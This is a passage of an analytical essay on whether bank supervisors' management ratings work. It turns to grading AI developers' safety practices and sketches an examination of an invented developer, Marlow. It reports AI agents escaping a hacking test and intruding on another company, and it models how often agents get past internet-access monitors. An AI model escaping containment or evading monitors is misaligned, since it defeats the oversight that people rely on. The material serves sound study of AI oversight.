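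*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared federally chartered thrifts in this district with thrifts elsewhere that followed the same federal rules. Without normal supervision, the district's thrifts raised their risky property investments by about 7 percentage points of total assets. They also grew much faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger. A thrift with capital equal to 3% of its assets would have lost nearly all of that capital if the extra investments had fallen 40% in value.

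More of these thrifts later failed. Their failures also cost the insurance fund more, partly because they held more bad assets and partly because supervisors took longer to close them. The southern economy could have caused the same pattern, so Kandrac and Schlusche checked the region's commercial banks, which had a different supervisor, and found no similar change.

According to Kandrac and Schlusche, the agency's national chairman sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks in 1986. An earlier version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), reports that the extra risk-taking, which had begun when supervisors left, stopped after the outside staff arrived. This timing is strong evidence that the absence of supervisors caused the extra risk-taking.

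The experiment is also relevant to judging management. At the time, examiners checked thrifts' accounts for breaches of the rules but were not allowed to judge what the assets were worth. Supervisors could assess the assets and the managers' competence, and press the board to make changes. The mass resignation was among the supervisors, so the district mainly lost the people who exercised judgement. But the number of examinations also fell sharply and did not recover until 1986, so the study cannot separate the value of judgement from that of basic checks.

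Going from normal supervision to almost none is an extreme change, and thrifts had only recently been allowed to make many of these investments. The study shows that removing supervisors can be disastrous, but it provides much less evidence about whether a bank with eight supervisors would be safer with 20.

### Banks that receive more attention

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied a smaller difference in supervision. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors in each give extra attention to its largest banks. A bank with $30 billion in assets might be the third largest in one district and the tenth in another. In 2016, the researchers reported in Liberty Street Economics that the top five banks in a district got 15 to 50% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside the top five.

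The banks that received more attention from supervisors had less risky loans and more stable results, and suffered less when the whole industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. In their summary of this work, Kandrac and Schlusche add that these banks set aside about as much money for bad loans as the others, even though fewer of their borrowers were behind on payments. This suggests that supervision made them more cautious.

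This result is probably more useful to a regulator than the Dallas one, because few governments are choosing between supervision and none. But it is easier to dispute, because banks did not receive the extra attention at random. The study matched banks on size and allowed for complexity and risk, but the leading bank in a region may also have more to lose from a local scandal. The study measures supervision in hours, so it cannot show whether examiners spent them judging managers or checking loans.

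Closer supervision could still harm the economy if it made banks refuse good borrowers. Correia and colleagues found that strict supervision reduced lending in the 2008 crisis. Granja and Leuz (2024), in *The Death of a Regulator*, found the opposite after the crisis. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had rated Washington Mutual so generously, and in 2011 its banks moved to stricter supervisors. Those banks then increased their small-business lending by roughly 10%, and the increase was concentrated in banks with plenty of capital.

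Granja and Leuz suggest that the new supervisors corrected weaknesses in the banks' management and lending. The two results are compatible if strict supervision makes weak banks stop lending in a crisis but helps sound banks lend more competently afterwards. However, Granja and Leuz measured lending, so their study cannot show that the stricter supervisors prevented failures.

### Whether stronger risk controls protect a bank

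Supervision of management can only work if better risk management leads to better results. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) tested this in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They scored the strength and independence of risk management at large American bank holding companies, based on factors such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. Companies with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better profits and share prices.

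An outsider could collect much of this information without visiting the bank, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to grade management. But cautious executives may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. In that case, ordering a reckless bank to hire such an officer might change little. Silicon Valley Bank replaced its chief risk officer and hired experienced deputies in 2022 without reducing its main risks. The study also did not involve supervisors' grades, so it is evidence that good risk management matters but not that examiners can recognise it.

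### Why failures alone cannot settle the question

Inspectors general investigate banks that fail, so their reports leave out the banks that supervisors saved. Suppose 50 banks have a serious weakness, supervisors persuade 45 to fix it, and the other five fail. An investigator who reads the files on those five will find five missed opportunities and no successes, although supervisors dealt with the problem at 90% of the banks.

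Supervisors can abuse this argument by claiming to have prevented any number of failures. Some of the 45 banks might have survived without fixing anything, and only a comparison group can show how many. The Dallas thrifts are therefore better evidence than any report on a single bank.

Hindsight also makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. In early 2022, few people expected the Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate from about 0.25% to 4.5% by December. If rates had fallen, Silicon Valley Bank's bonds would have gained value, and an examiner who had demanded that the bank sell them might have looked foolish. When Tarullo asked a former senior supervisor what had gone wrong at the bank, the answer was "Everything." The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that its reviewers also had the benefit of hindsight, and adds that staff wrote the review in less than seven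 weeks.

One way to correct for hindsight is to ask which decisions would have been wrong even if the bank had survived. Failing to predict the speed of the run was not one of them, since no large American bank had ever lost deposits so quickly. But it is fair to criticize the bank for relaxing a stress test because it kept failing it, and to criticize supervisors because they knew the bank was breaking its own limits and apparently a federal rule.

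The official reports contain very little about what supervisors said to one another, so it is often impossible to tell whether an examiner missed a danger or raised it and was overruled. More training might help examiners notice dangers, but it would not keep them from being overruled.

### Safer banks and system-wide crises

The evidence that supervision makes individual banks less risky is fairly strong. Kandrac and Schlusche show that banks became riskier after a drastic loss of supervisors, and Hirtle and her colleagues find that a modest increase in supervisors' attention made banks less risky. Tarullo is sceptical about supervision in its present form, but he concludes that the research as a whole suggests supervision has made the banking system safer.

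There is much less evidence that supervising management prevents system-wide crises. Thrifts near Dallas did worse than others in the savings and loan crisis, but hundreds also failed in districts that had kept their supervisors. The 2008 crisis happened even though the United States had thousands of bank examiners. Perhaps both crises would have been worse without supervision, but researchers can't observe what would have happened without it.

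The risk of a crisis also depends on what banks have in common, not just on how well each one is run. Suppose that ten banks each have a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that three or more fail in the same year is about 0.09%. If they would only fail together, from a single shock, the chance is 2%. Supervisors who halved every bank's risk without changing what the banks had in common would reduce that to 1%, still more than ten times the 0.09% for independent banks.

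Supervisors may be especially bad at noticing dangers common to many banks, because they can share the industry's mistaken beliefs. Before 2023, both bankers and examiners treated government bonds as safe and business customers as loyal. An examiner who compares a bank with its peers will not see a problem they all have.

But some crises begin with one or two unusually bad banks. This seems to have happened in 2023, when the government had to guarantee the uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature and offer generous loans to other banks to stop the panic from spreading. If supervisors had made Silicon Valley Bank reduce its risks in 2021, they would probably have prevented most of this. Good supervision of individual firms is therefore most likely to prevent a crisis when the danger comes mainly from a few of them.

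The Federal Reserve has staff who look for dangers across many banks. On 14 February 2023, they briefed the Board on rising interest rates and gave Silicon Valley Bank's parent company as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks". The bank failed 24 days later. The review could not establish whether the staff's work had affected how the supervisors assigned to the bank treated it.

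## The dispute over how much a management rating should count

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors gave it a poor grade for management while its capital and earnings still looked satisfactory. Since November 2025, American regulators have moved to make such a grade harder to give and to reduce its consequences for the bank. Banks complain that examiners punished them for untidy paperwork. Critics, including several state regulators, fear that examiners will now have to wait to act until bad management has put a bank's finances at risk.

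### The Federal Reserve's change for the largest banks

A large banking group that counts as "well managed" can expand into some businesses without asking permission. It used to lose that status if any of its three grades was deficient. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve decided that a group could keep the status with a single "deficient-1", the milder of the two failing grades. A group can therefore count as well managed even though supervisors have found its governance and controls deficient.

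A group rated "deficient-2" still loses its status. PolicyRisk's *Fed Revamps Rating System for Big Banks and Insurers* (2025) reports that the change took effect on 16 January 2026 and that the Federal Reserve still presumes it will take formal enforcement action against such a group.

Campbell (2026), in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, reported in June that roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now counted as well managed, up sharply from 2024. Some of these banks may have fixed their problems, but the new definition would have raised the share even if none had, and that part of the increase is rating inflation. The old definition may still have been too harsh, because one deficient grade outweighed two good ones.

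### The new CAMELS definitions

In May 2026 the FFIEC proposed comparable changes to CAMELS, which agencies use to grade more than 8,500 banks and credit unions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). Examiners would no longer give Management "special consideration" when they set the composite rating. They could generally rate Management 3 or worse only if weak risk management resulted in "material financial risk" to the bank. Without that risk, they could still do so for unreliable financial or regulatory reporting, a failure to safeguard assets, or significant noncompliance with the law.

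The composite rating would also depend more on a bank's finances. The FFIEC explained in the Federal Register that a composite 3 would require either less than satisfactory financial performance or inadequate risk management that results in material financial risk. A composite 4 would require deficient financial performance.

Four of the twelve Management factors would disappear: whether a bank has enough capable managers and successors, whether it acts on recommendations from auditors and supervisors, whether it is willing to serve its community, and its overall performance. Removing overall performance from the list is an improvement because the grade would depend less on profits. Examiners could consider an unlisted factor only in exceptional circumstances or because business practices had changed, and they would have to explain it in writing.

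The FFIEC (2026) announced final revisions to CAMELS on 4 December that keep its basic structure and concentrate on factors that materially affect a bank's finances and risks. The announcement does not define "material financial risk" or list changes from the May proposal.

The FFIEC can only recommend a rating system. When it announced this one, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the National Credit Union Administration still had to adopt it. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will use the existing definitions until it adopts new ones, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

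### The case for counting management less

Banks mainly complain that examiners lower their grades over policies and documents that pose no threat to their safety. The Bank Policy Institute, the lobby for large banks, wants to abolish the Management rating. Tabitha Edgens, its co-head of regulatory affairs, wrote that judgements about governance should affect ratings only through "their demonstrated effect on material financial risk", as American Banker's *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (2026) reports. Banking Dive reports that the institute would accept a narrower component for operational risks and internal controls instead.

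A needless downgrade can harm borrowers. The FFIEC cites research by Kupiec and colleagues, who tried to account for other differences and found that lending grew substantially more slowly at downgraded banks. If examiners downgraded a sound bank over a missing document, some borrowers lost loans for no good reason.

Greg Baer, chief executive of the Bank Policy Institute, overstates what the agencies found. In American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul*, he treats their finding that Management was the most influential component from 2000 to 2025 as an acknowledgement that it has had "undue weight". The Federal Register notice attributes the complaint about excessive weight to the industry. The agencies themselves found only that Management was influential, which is to be expected when the definitions told examiners to give it special consideration.

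More useful figures would be how many banks got a 3 for Management when all their other grades were 1 or 2, and how many of those later got into trouble. The agencies have the data to calculate both, but the notice includes neither.

The complaint that examiners count one fault several times is stronger. Under the 1996 definitions, examiners consider managers' ability to control risk in the other five components as well as in Management. Halden's outdated interest-rate model counted against it under both market risk and Management. The extra weight given to Management in the composite made the fault count for even more. The proposal would remove the broad wording about managers' abilities from the other five components, which should solve much of the problem. But the FFIEC could have made that change and still let examiners give a 3 for bad controls alone.

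Peter Sullivan, the general counsel of Flagstar Bank, objected on legal grounds. Regulators created the ratings in 1979 as an internal tool for deciding which banks needed attention. The ratings now have automatic financial and legal consequences, although the agencies never put the standards behind them through the formal procedure for making a binding rule. Sullivan wants the agencies either to follow that procedure or to go back to using the ratings internally. His second option suggests letting examiners give poor ratings early but attaching fewer automatic penalties to them, which differs from the FFIEC's remedy.

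### The case against

Rossi (2026) argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that weak risk management is a well-established sign of serious trouble to come. A finance professor who used to manage risk at large banks, he cites Washington Mutual, Citi, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. These examples would be more persuasive if he also showed how many banks with equally weak controls came to no harm.

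Rossi would add a seventh component for risk management. Examiners would base it partly on things they can count or check, such as turnover among senior risk staff, the qualifications of directors on the risk committee, and the number and severity of supervisory findings. The idea is promising because Ellul and Yerramilli's scores, which used similar information, were higher at the banks that did better in the 2008 crisis. But the number of findings would be a poor measure because it depends on how strict the examiners are.

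Several state regulators also object. David Herndon, the bank commissioner of Kansas, calls Management the most important factor in CAMELS and wants examiners to keep reviewing succession plans. At a small bank, one person may know all the large borrowers and approve most of the loans. That person's sudden death could endanger the bank even if its accounts looked healthy.

Susana Soriano, of Illinois's banking regulator, sees the overlap that the Bank Policy Institute complains about as a reason for examiners to assess management. She argues that the quality of management helps determine every other component. Sean Vanatta, a historian of bank supervision, wrote that supervision has been most valuable when it acts on "emerging, ambiguous, and not-yet-material risks".

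The FFIEC accepts part of this argument. It acknowledges that managers might neglect controls that no longer affect their grades, and that a bank could pay more to deal with a risk it left too long. It also cites Correia and colleagues as evidence that existing ratings have been more informative about failure than balance-sheet measures alone. This is a weak reason for caution about changing the ratings, because the study tested the composite rating rather than the Management rating, and public accounts were more informative several years before failure.

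Some boards may keep their controls strong anyway, because a later administration could restore the old definitions. In *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp*, Alix advises boards to understand how their bank assesses matters such as succession and suppliers, especially if "the regulatory goalposts move again".

### What counts as material financial risk

Both supporters and opponents of the proposal criticized it for not defining "material financial risk". William Mellin of the New York Credit Union Association warned that an undefined term could preserve the discretion the FFIEC wants to limit. California's regulator, KC Mohseni, called the lack of a definition "a glaring omission". The Independent Community Bankers of America suggested "material safety and soundness concern" instead, which is no clearer. It also asked for a standard that accounts for a bank's size,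 so that the largest banks would not escape scrutiny.

How early examiners can act under the new definitions depends largely on what "risk" means. If it means exposure to a possible loss, Silicon Valley Bank's long-term bonds were a material financial risk in 2021 and examiners could have acted then, but if it means damage visible in the accounts, they would have had to wait until interest rates rose. The Federal Register notice somewhat supports the first reading, because it lists "observable deterioration of financial condition" separately from material financial risk.

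Senators John Hickenlooper and Elizabeth Warren fear the second reading. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), they ask the FFIEC to include "risks that could develop into material financial risks". Almost any weakness could develop into one, so their wording would restore most of the old discretion. James Hunsanger, of Michigan State University Federal Credit Union, made a better suggestion in his comment letter. He would require objective evidence that a weakness is reasonably likely to create material financial risk if the bank does nothing about it.

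### Halden under the old and new definitions

Halden, the invented bank with sound finances and weak controls, got a 3 for Management in 2025, and its other grades were all 2 or better. Suppose examiners make the same findings under the definitions proposed in May 2026.

| What examiners found | 1996 definitions | Proposed definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Six of 30 sampled property loans had no independent valuation | Supports a 3 | Supports a 3 only if it results in material financial risk or is significant noncompliance with the law |
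| Executives gave the board the wrong number of such loans | Supports a 3 | Supports a 3 if it makes financial or regulatory reporting unreliable, which is doubtful for an internal report |
| The interest-rate model was out of date | Counts under Management and market risk | Still counts under both, but the exposure is probably too small to justify a 3 |
| The chief lending officer promised money before the risk review | Supports a 3 | Still counts, but needs a link to material financial risk |

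The sample suggests that about 40 of Halden's 200 recent property loans lack a valuation. If these loans average $2 million, they total $80 million. In a mild downturn, Halden might lose an extra 5% on them, or $4 million, which is 2% of its $200 million in capital. In a property crash, it might lose an extra 30%, or $24 million, which is 12% of its capital. An examiner thinking of a mild downturn could reasonably give Halden a 2, and one thinking of a crash could give it a 3. The proposed threshold would therefore leave examiners a lot of discretion.

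They might be able to avoid the question. Federal rules require an appraisal for most commercial property loans above $500,000, so the missing valuations would probably also break the law. But the proposal does not define "significant" noncompliance either, and the American Bankers Association asked for that definition too.

Suppose Halden had obtained every valuation and had only the other three faults. Examiners would struggle to justify a 3, but Halden would not fit the definition of a 2 either, which allows only minor weaknesses. The proposal has no obvious grade for a bank with serious weaknesses that have not yet put its finances at risk. Examiners who applied the threshold would probably choose a 2.

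With a 2 for Management rather than a 3, Halden could go 18 months between examinations instead of 12. If it makes 200 property loans a year and a fifth of them still lack a valuation, it would make another 20 such loans, worth $40 million, in the extra six months. If the better grade also lowered its insurance premium, Halden would have less reason to pay for a competent audit team. But if all its borrowers repaid, the old definitions would have made Halden pay higher premiums for a weakness that never caused a loss.

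### Acting on weak controls or waiting

Whether a regulator should act on weak controls or wait until the risk is measurable depends mainly on how often weak controls lead to harm and how much of that harm a firm can still prevent once the risk is measurable.

Suppose better controls would cost Halden $1 million, and without them it has a 10% chance of losing $24 million. If examiners insist on the controls now and these prevent the whole loss, the expected gain is $1.4 million ($2.4 million minus $1 million). If examiners wait, Halden pays for the controls only if the danger appears. Waiting is better only if Halden can still prevent more than about 63% of the loss then.

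This calculation assumes that examiners can recognise weak controls, and the case for acting early is much weaker if their judgements are unreliable. If half the banks they criticise actually have good controls, the average chance of a loss falls to 5%, and waiting is better as long as a bank can still prevent just over a fifth of the loss.

Bad loans often give a bank some time to respond, because borrowers fall behind over months or years, but a run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank leaves almost none. Examiners should therefore need less proof to give a poor grade for a bad emergency funding plan than for badly kept loan files. If Marlow's model helped someone make a weapon, there might also be no measurable loss until the attack.

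Regulators can also accept weaker evidence when the correction is cheap. At $5,000 each, valuations for Halden's 40 loans would cost $200,000, which would be worthwhile if they reduced the chance of a $24 million loss by one percentage point. Blocking a merger could cost Halden far more, so regulators should have stronger evidence before they do it.

American regulators are instead requiring more proof before they order corrections or impose penalties. In November 2026, the OCC and the FDIC raised their standard for issuing a matter requiring attention. Examiners can still tell a bank about lesser faults through "supervisory observations", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks*. But the proposed definitions would drop the factor that lets examiners lower a bank's Management rating for ignoring such advice. Halden could then leave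 its interest-rate model out of date with little risk to its rating until its interest-rate exposure became large.

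## Whether an AI developer's risk management can be graded reliably

Bank examiners have a bank's detailed accounts and hundreds of past failures to learn from, yet people still dispute how far to trust their Management ratings. Anyone who grades an AI developer has neither kind of evidence, but several private groups have done so anyway, mostly using documents that the companies publish.

### Two tests for a grade

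Independent graders who look at the same developer should usually give it the same grade, because a grade that depends mostly on who gave it can't predict much. Agreement is not enough, though, since two graders could agree perfectly by counting the pages in a safety framework. Developers with better grades should also later do better on outcomes that matter, such as how often their safeguards fail.

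Raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two examiners each rate 80% of developers satisfactory. If they handed out grades at random in those proportions, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when graders agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If the two examiners agreed on 76% of developers, and chance alone would produce 68% agreement, kappa would be (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25, which is a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

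### How private groups grade developers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The idea of grading these documents goes back to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), in which Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung set out seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 more concrete indicators. They did not grade any company themselves. They argued that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that governments should ultimately decide whether a framework is adequate.

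They also suggested multiplying the marks for a framework's effectiveness, the company's adherence to it and the assurance it gives outsiders. A company with marks of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.63, slightly more than a company with 0.6 for all three, but multiplying gives the first company 0.08 and the second 0.22. This suits safety because even an excellent plan gives no protection if nobody follows it. Their formula also weights each part, but when the parts are multiplied, the weights change every company's score by the same factor and don't affect the ranking.

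*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, uses a much more detailed scoring system. It scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises decisions about them. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% if it covers the topic partially and 50% if it covers it moderately well. Saying the company "will" do something earns more than saying it "may consider" it.

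Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, so most could improve a lot without inventing new practices. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a post resembling an executive risk officer. Banks with a senior and well-paid risk officer did better in the 2008 crisis, so the lack of one may matter for AI developers too, although nobody has tested this.

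These scores cannot show whether a developer keeps its promises, because the researchers read only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for defining a danger threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 2025 scores may not describe the current frameworks.

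The broadest scheme is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas.

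Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel criticised the four leading companies for weakening or dropping promises to pause development unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. A good grade for a promise can therefore quickly become outdated if the company is free to rewrite the promise.

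Some of the institute's indicators have little to do with how a company manages risk. One records whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe, and another whether it answered the institute's survey. A regulator could not lower a company's grade over a policy disagreement, and it would have legal powers to get answers.

### Whether the schemes agree

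AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, scored developers on seven weighted categories. The table also includes the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), because it came out in the same month as the AI Lab Watch scores. Its scores run from 0 to 4.3. Five developers appear in all three schemes.

| Developer | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | SaferAI, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
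|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 2.64 | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 17% | 2.10 | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 1.76 | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 5% | 1.06 | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | 3% | 1.23 | 16% | 0.65 |

All three 2025 rankings of five AI developers put Anthropic first, but the evidence that they agree about the other four is weak. Any two of the rankings agree about which developer is better in eight of the ten possible pairs, and two random rankings would agree on at least eight about 12% of the time. Without Anthropic, any two agree on only four of the six remaining pairs, and two random rankings would agree on at least four about 38% of the time.

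The scoring schemes disagree partly because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta beat Google DeepMind in their scoring because Meta's framework made firmer commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. The other schemes also count safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind does better. This explanation is fair, but the differences between schemes let a company choose which ranking to advertise.

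The schemes also share evidence, which can lead their graders to the same mistake, so even their agreement counts for less than it seems to. The institute's 2026 panel used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence when grading safety frameworks. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research for the grades on existential safety.

Agreement among graders within each scheme is harder to check. The institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, and an average of 2.0 could come from three experts who each gave a C or from one who gave an A and two who gave a D. OpenAI scored 0.27 points higher than Google DeepMind in the 2026 index. If all seven experts had graded every area, one expert changing Google DeepMind's grade from C to A in every area would have raised its score by 0.29 and put it ahead of OpenAI. Not every expert graded every area, so one person's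 opinion could count for even more.

One SaferAI researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth. Two more reviewed the scores, and the team discussed them until disagreements were minimal. This is a good way to catch errors, but it doesn't show how often people would have disagreed if they had worked alone. SaferAI could have estimated that reasonably well by having two people separately score 78 of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, chosen at random. Another team could still do this, because SaferAI published its quotations and reasons for every score.

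SaferAI also helped G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and G42 then came third. The paper discloses this, and G42 may have earned its place by taking good advice. Still, a regulator should not let anyone grade a plan they helped write.

### What the grades said about OpenAI before July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. If the grades measured how well developers contain their models, they would ideally include a warning about OpenAI.

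A year earlier, AI Lab Watch had given OpenAI 2% for guarding against models that scheme against their developers, and 0% for preparing for extreme security threats. But no developer scored above 8% on scheming or 5% on security. If a grader gives every developer a very low score, its scores will seem to have predicted an incident at any of them.

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest score of any developer, 63%, for classifying known risks. In its framework, OpenAI separately tracked the risks that a model might copy itself or undermine its safeguards, which were quite close to the danger that materialised. The researchers also found that developers' measures against losing control of a model were very underdeveloped and consisted mostly of research they hoped to do. This was a good warning about the industry as a whole, but not about OpenAI in particular.

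The most relevant warning is in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which uses evidence from before 3 June. The institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before it used them widely. Most of the agents in July's intrusion were copies of an unreleased internal model. But the intrusion began in a test, whereas the advice concerned broad internal use and did not address whether OpenAI's test environment was properly isolated. The same index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. The institute admits that it cannot assess matters such as cybersecurity spending, because companies rarely disclose them.

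OpenAI and Anthropic have the two best overall grades in the index, and both have disclosed escapes of this kind. This could mean the grades are unreliable, but there are other possible explanations. Both companies have very capable models and test them for dangerous skills, and a company with a lower grade might have kept a similar incident quiet.

One incident can't show whether a ranking is reliable. A random ranking of the nine companies would have had a one-in-three chance of putting OpenAI in the bottom three, so a ranking that had put it there would have been only weakly supported by the incident.

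### How often experts agree about AI safety research

No one has measured how often two examiners would agree about the same developer's controls. The closest evidence is from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), which measured how often AI safety researchers agree about which of two research proposals is better.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two scorers she had not talked to.

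Before the discussions, the researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time. Chance would produce 50%, so kappa was about 0.06. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time, so the discussions did not improve agreement overall. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher still had strong confidence in her judgement after the discussion. The final test keeps 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had also scored the proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that experts agree on 77% of these pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.54.

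An examiner can't exclude hard cases in this way, because she has to grade every developer. But she could record how confident she is in each grade, and her agency could send those she is unsure of to another team.

The recorded discussions also show why people disagreed. In about a third of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, found it confusing or not known about earlier work. A second reader could fix many of these mistakes. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how future AI systems would behave. In 21%, they cared about different qualities in a proposal or combined them differently, and more training might not reduce their disagreement.

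AI models did worse. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the experts' choice 60% of the time, and none of the others was clearly better than chance. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's result might be due to chance. Swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. An AI regulator should therefore use models first for tasks where people can check the answer, such as searching logs for missing approvals, before trusting them to judge whether a safeguard is good enough.

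TASTE is only a rough proxy for examining a developer. The researchers had to guess the value of work that nobody had done, from a short document whose author they could not question. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a discussion site, doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. An examiner has weeks and can demand records of what has already happened. Two examiners would probably agree much more often than the researchers did about whether staff followed a rule. But they might agree no more often about whether the rule will be strict enough for the next model, because that depends on how they expect the model to behave. The test also treats the experts' preference as the right answer, even though experts can agree and still be wrong.

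### An examination of Marlow's internal controls

Suppose an official with full supervisory powers has six weeks and a team of five to examine how Marlow controls its own use of unreleased models.

**Documents.** She asks for Marlow's policy, a list of every model in internal use, and its incident records. The policy says staff must get written approval from the safety team before running a model with its safeguards off. It also says Marlow will stop using a model if the risk becomes "unacceptable", but does not define the word. Leaving this undefined is normal in the industry. Stelling and colleagues gave every developer they graded less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

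A bank examiner can compare a bank's accounts with legal minimums for capital and liquidity, and with the bank's own limits. Some of the best evidence against Silicon Valley Bank was that it kept breaking its own limits. The official can't catch Marlow breaking a limit that it never set, so she should make Marlow set one. For example, the limit could be that once a model passes a certain test of hacking skill, nobody may run it until the monitoring system catches a stated share of escape attempts. Marlow might choose an easy limit, so the official would compare it with the limits at other developers.

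**Interviews.** Marlow's head of research tells her that the safety team can stop any run. Two engineers say separately that approval takes nine days and that people usually start runs without it. The engineers may be exaggerating because they dislike the procedure, so she looks for records.

The safety team's log lists 400 approved runs in the past year. A sample from that log could never include a run that nobody had submitted for approval, so the examiner picks 40 runs at random from the computer system's own records. Six of them started before anyone had approved them, and two of those never got approval at all. The share of all runs that started without prior approval is probably between 7% and 29%. A second examiner would find this evidence hard to dispute.

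She then reads the 34 approvals that came on time. Most are one line long, and only three mention what would limit the damage if a model got out of its test environment. She thinks this is poor work. Another examiner might think one line is enough for a routine run, and no agreed standard exists for deciding who is right.

Marlow reports that its monitoring system catches 95% of agents' attempts to reach the internet. To repeat the evaluation, the examiner's technical staff write 100 new attempts and run them on Marlow's premises. The system catches 80 of them. Marlow had probably adjusted the system until it did well on the company's own tests.

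The examiner still has to decide how bad an 80% detection rate is. Suppose an agent makes up to 20 independent attempts to get out, and any attempt the system misses succeeds. If nobody stops the agent after an alert, its chance of getting out is about 99% with an 80% detection rate and 64% with a 95% rate. If the first alert automatically ends the run, the agent gets out only if the system misses its first attempt, so the chances fall to 20% and 5%. A company with an 80% detection rate and an automatic stop is therefore safer than one with a 95% rate and no stop, so the examiner learns more by asking what happens after an alert than by arguing about the detection rate.

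Outside testers have already done something like this for a real release. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes work on an OpenAI model by SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risks. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its preliminary findings four days later. With the external filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI supplied a new version, which refused every request in the same test, and released the model on 17 November. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so SecureBio found the weakness in the model's own refusals while the external filters were still working.

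A supervisor would want to repeat that test with requests the developer had never seen, because a developer can fix the answers to known requests without fixing the weakness behind them.

**Past findings.** After last year's examination, the official told Marlow that its testers should not report to the executive whose bonus depends on the release date. The new organisation chart shows that they now report to the head of safety. The official also asks for the pay records and finds that the executive still approves the testers' bonuses, so they still have a reason to please him even though Marlow has formally complied.

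The official now has to give Marlow a grade. An examiner at Halden, the invented bank, could compare possible losses on property loans with the bank's capital, but the official can't convert six runs that started without approval into a chance of catastrophe. She also has no record of hundreds of failed developers to show how often companies with this fault come to harm. She could reasonably give Marlow a 3 because staff ignore an important control, and a colleague could give it a 2 because no model has escaped.

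### How a regulator could test its own grades

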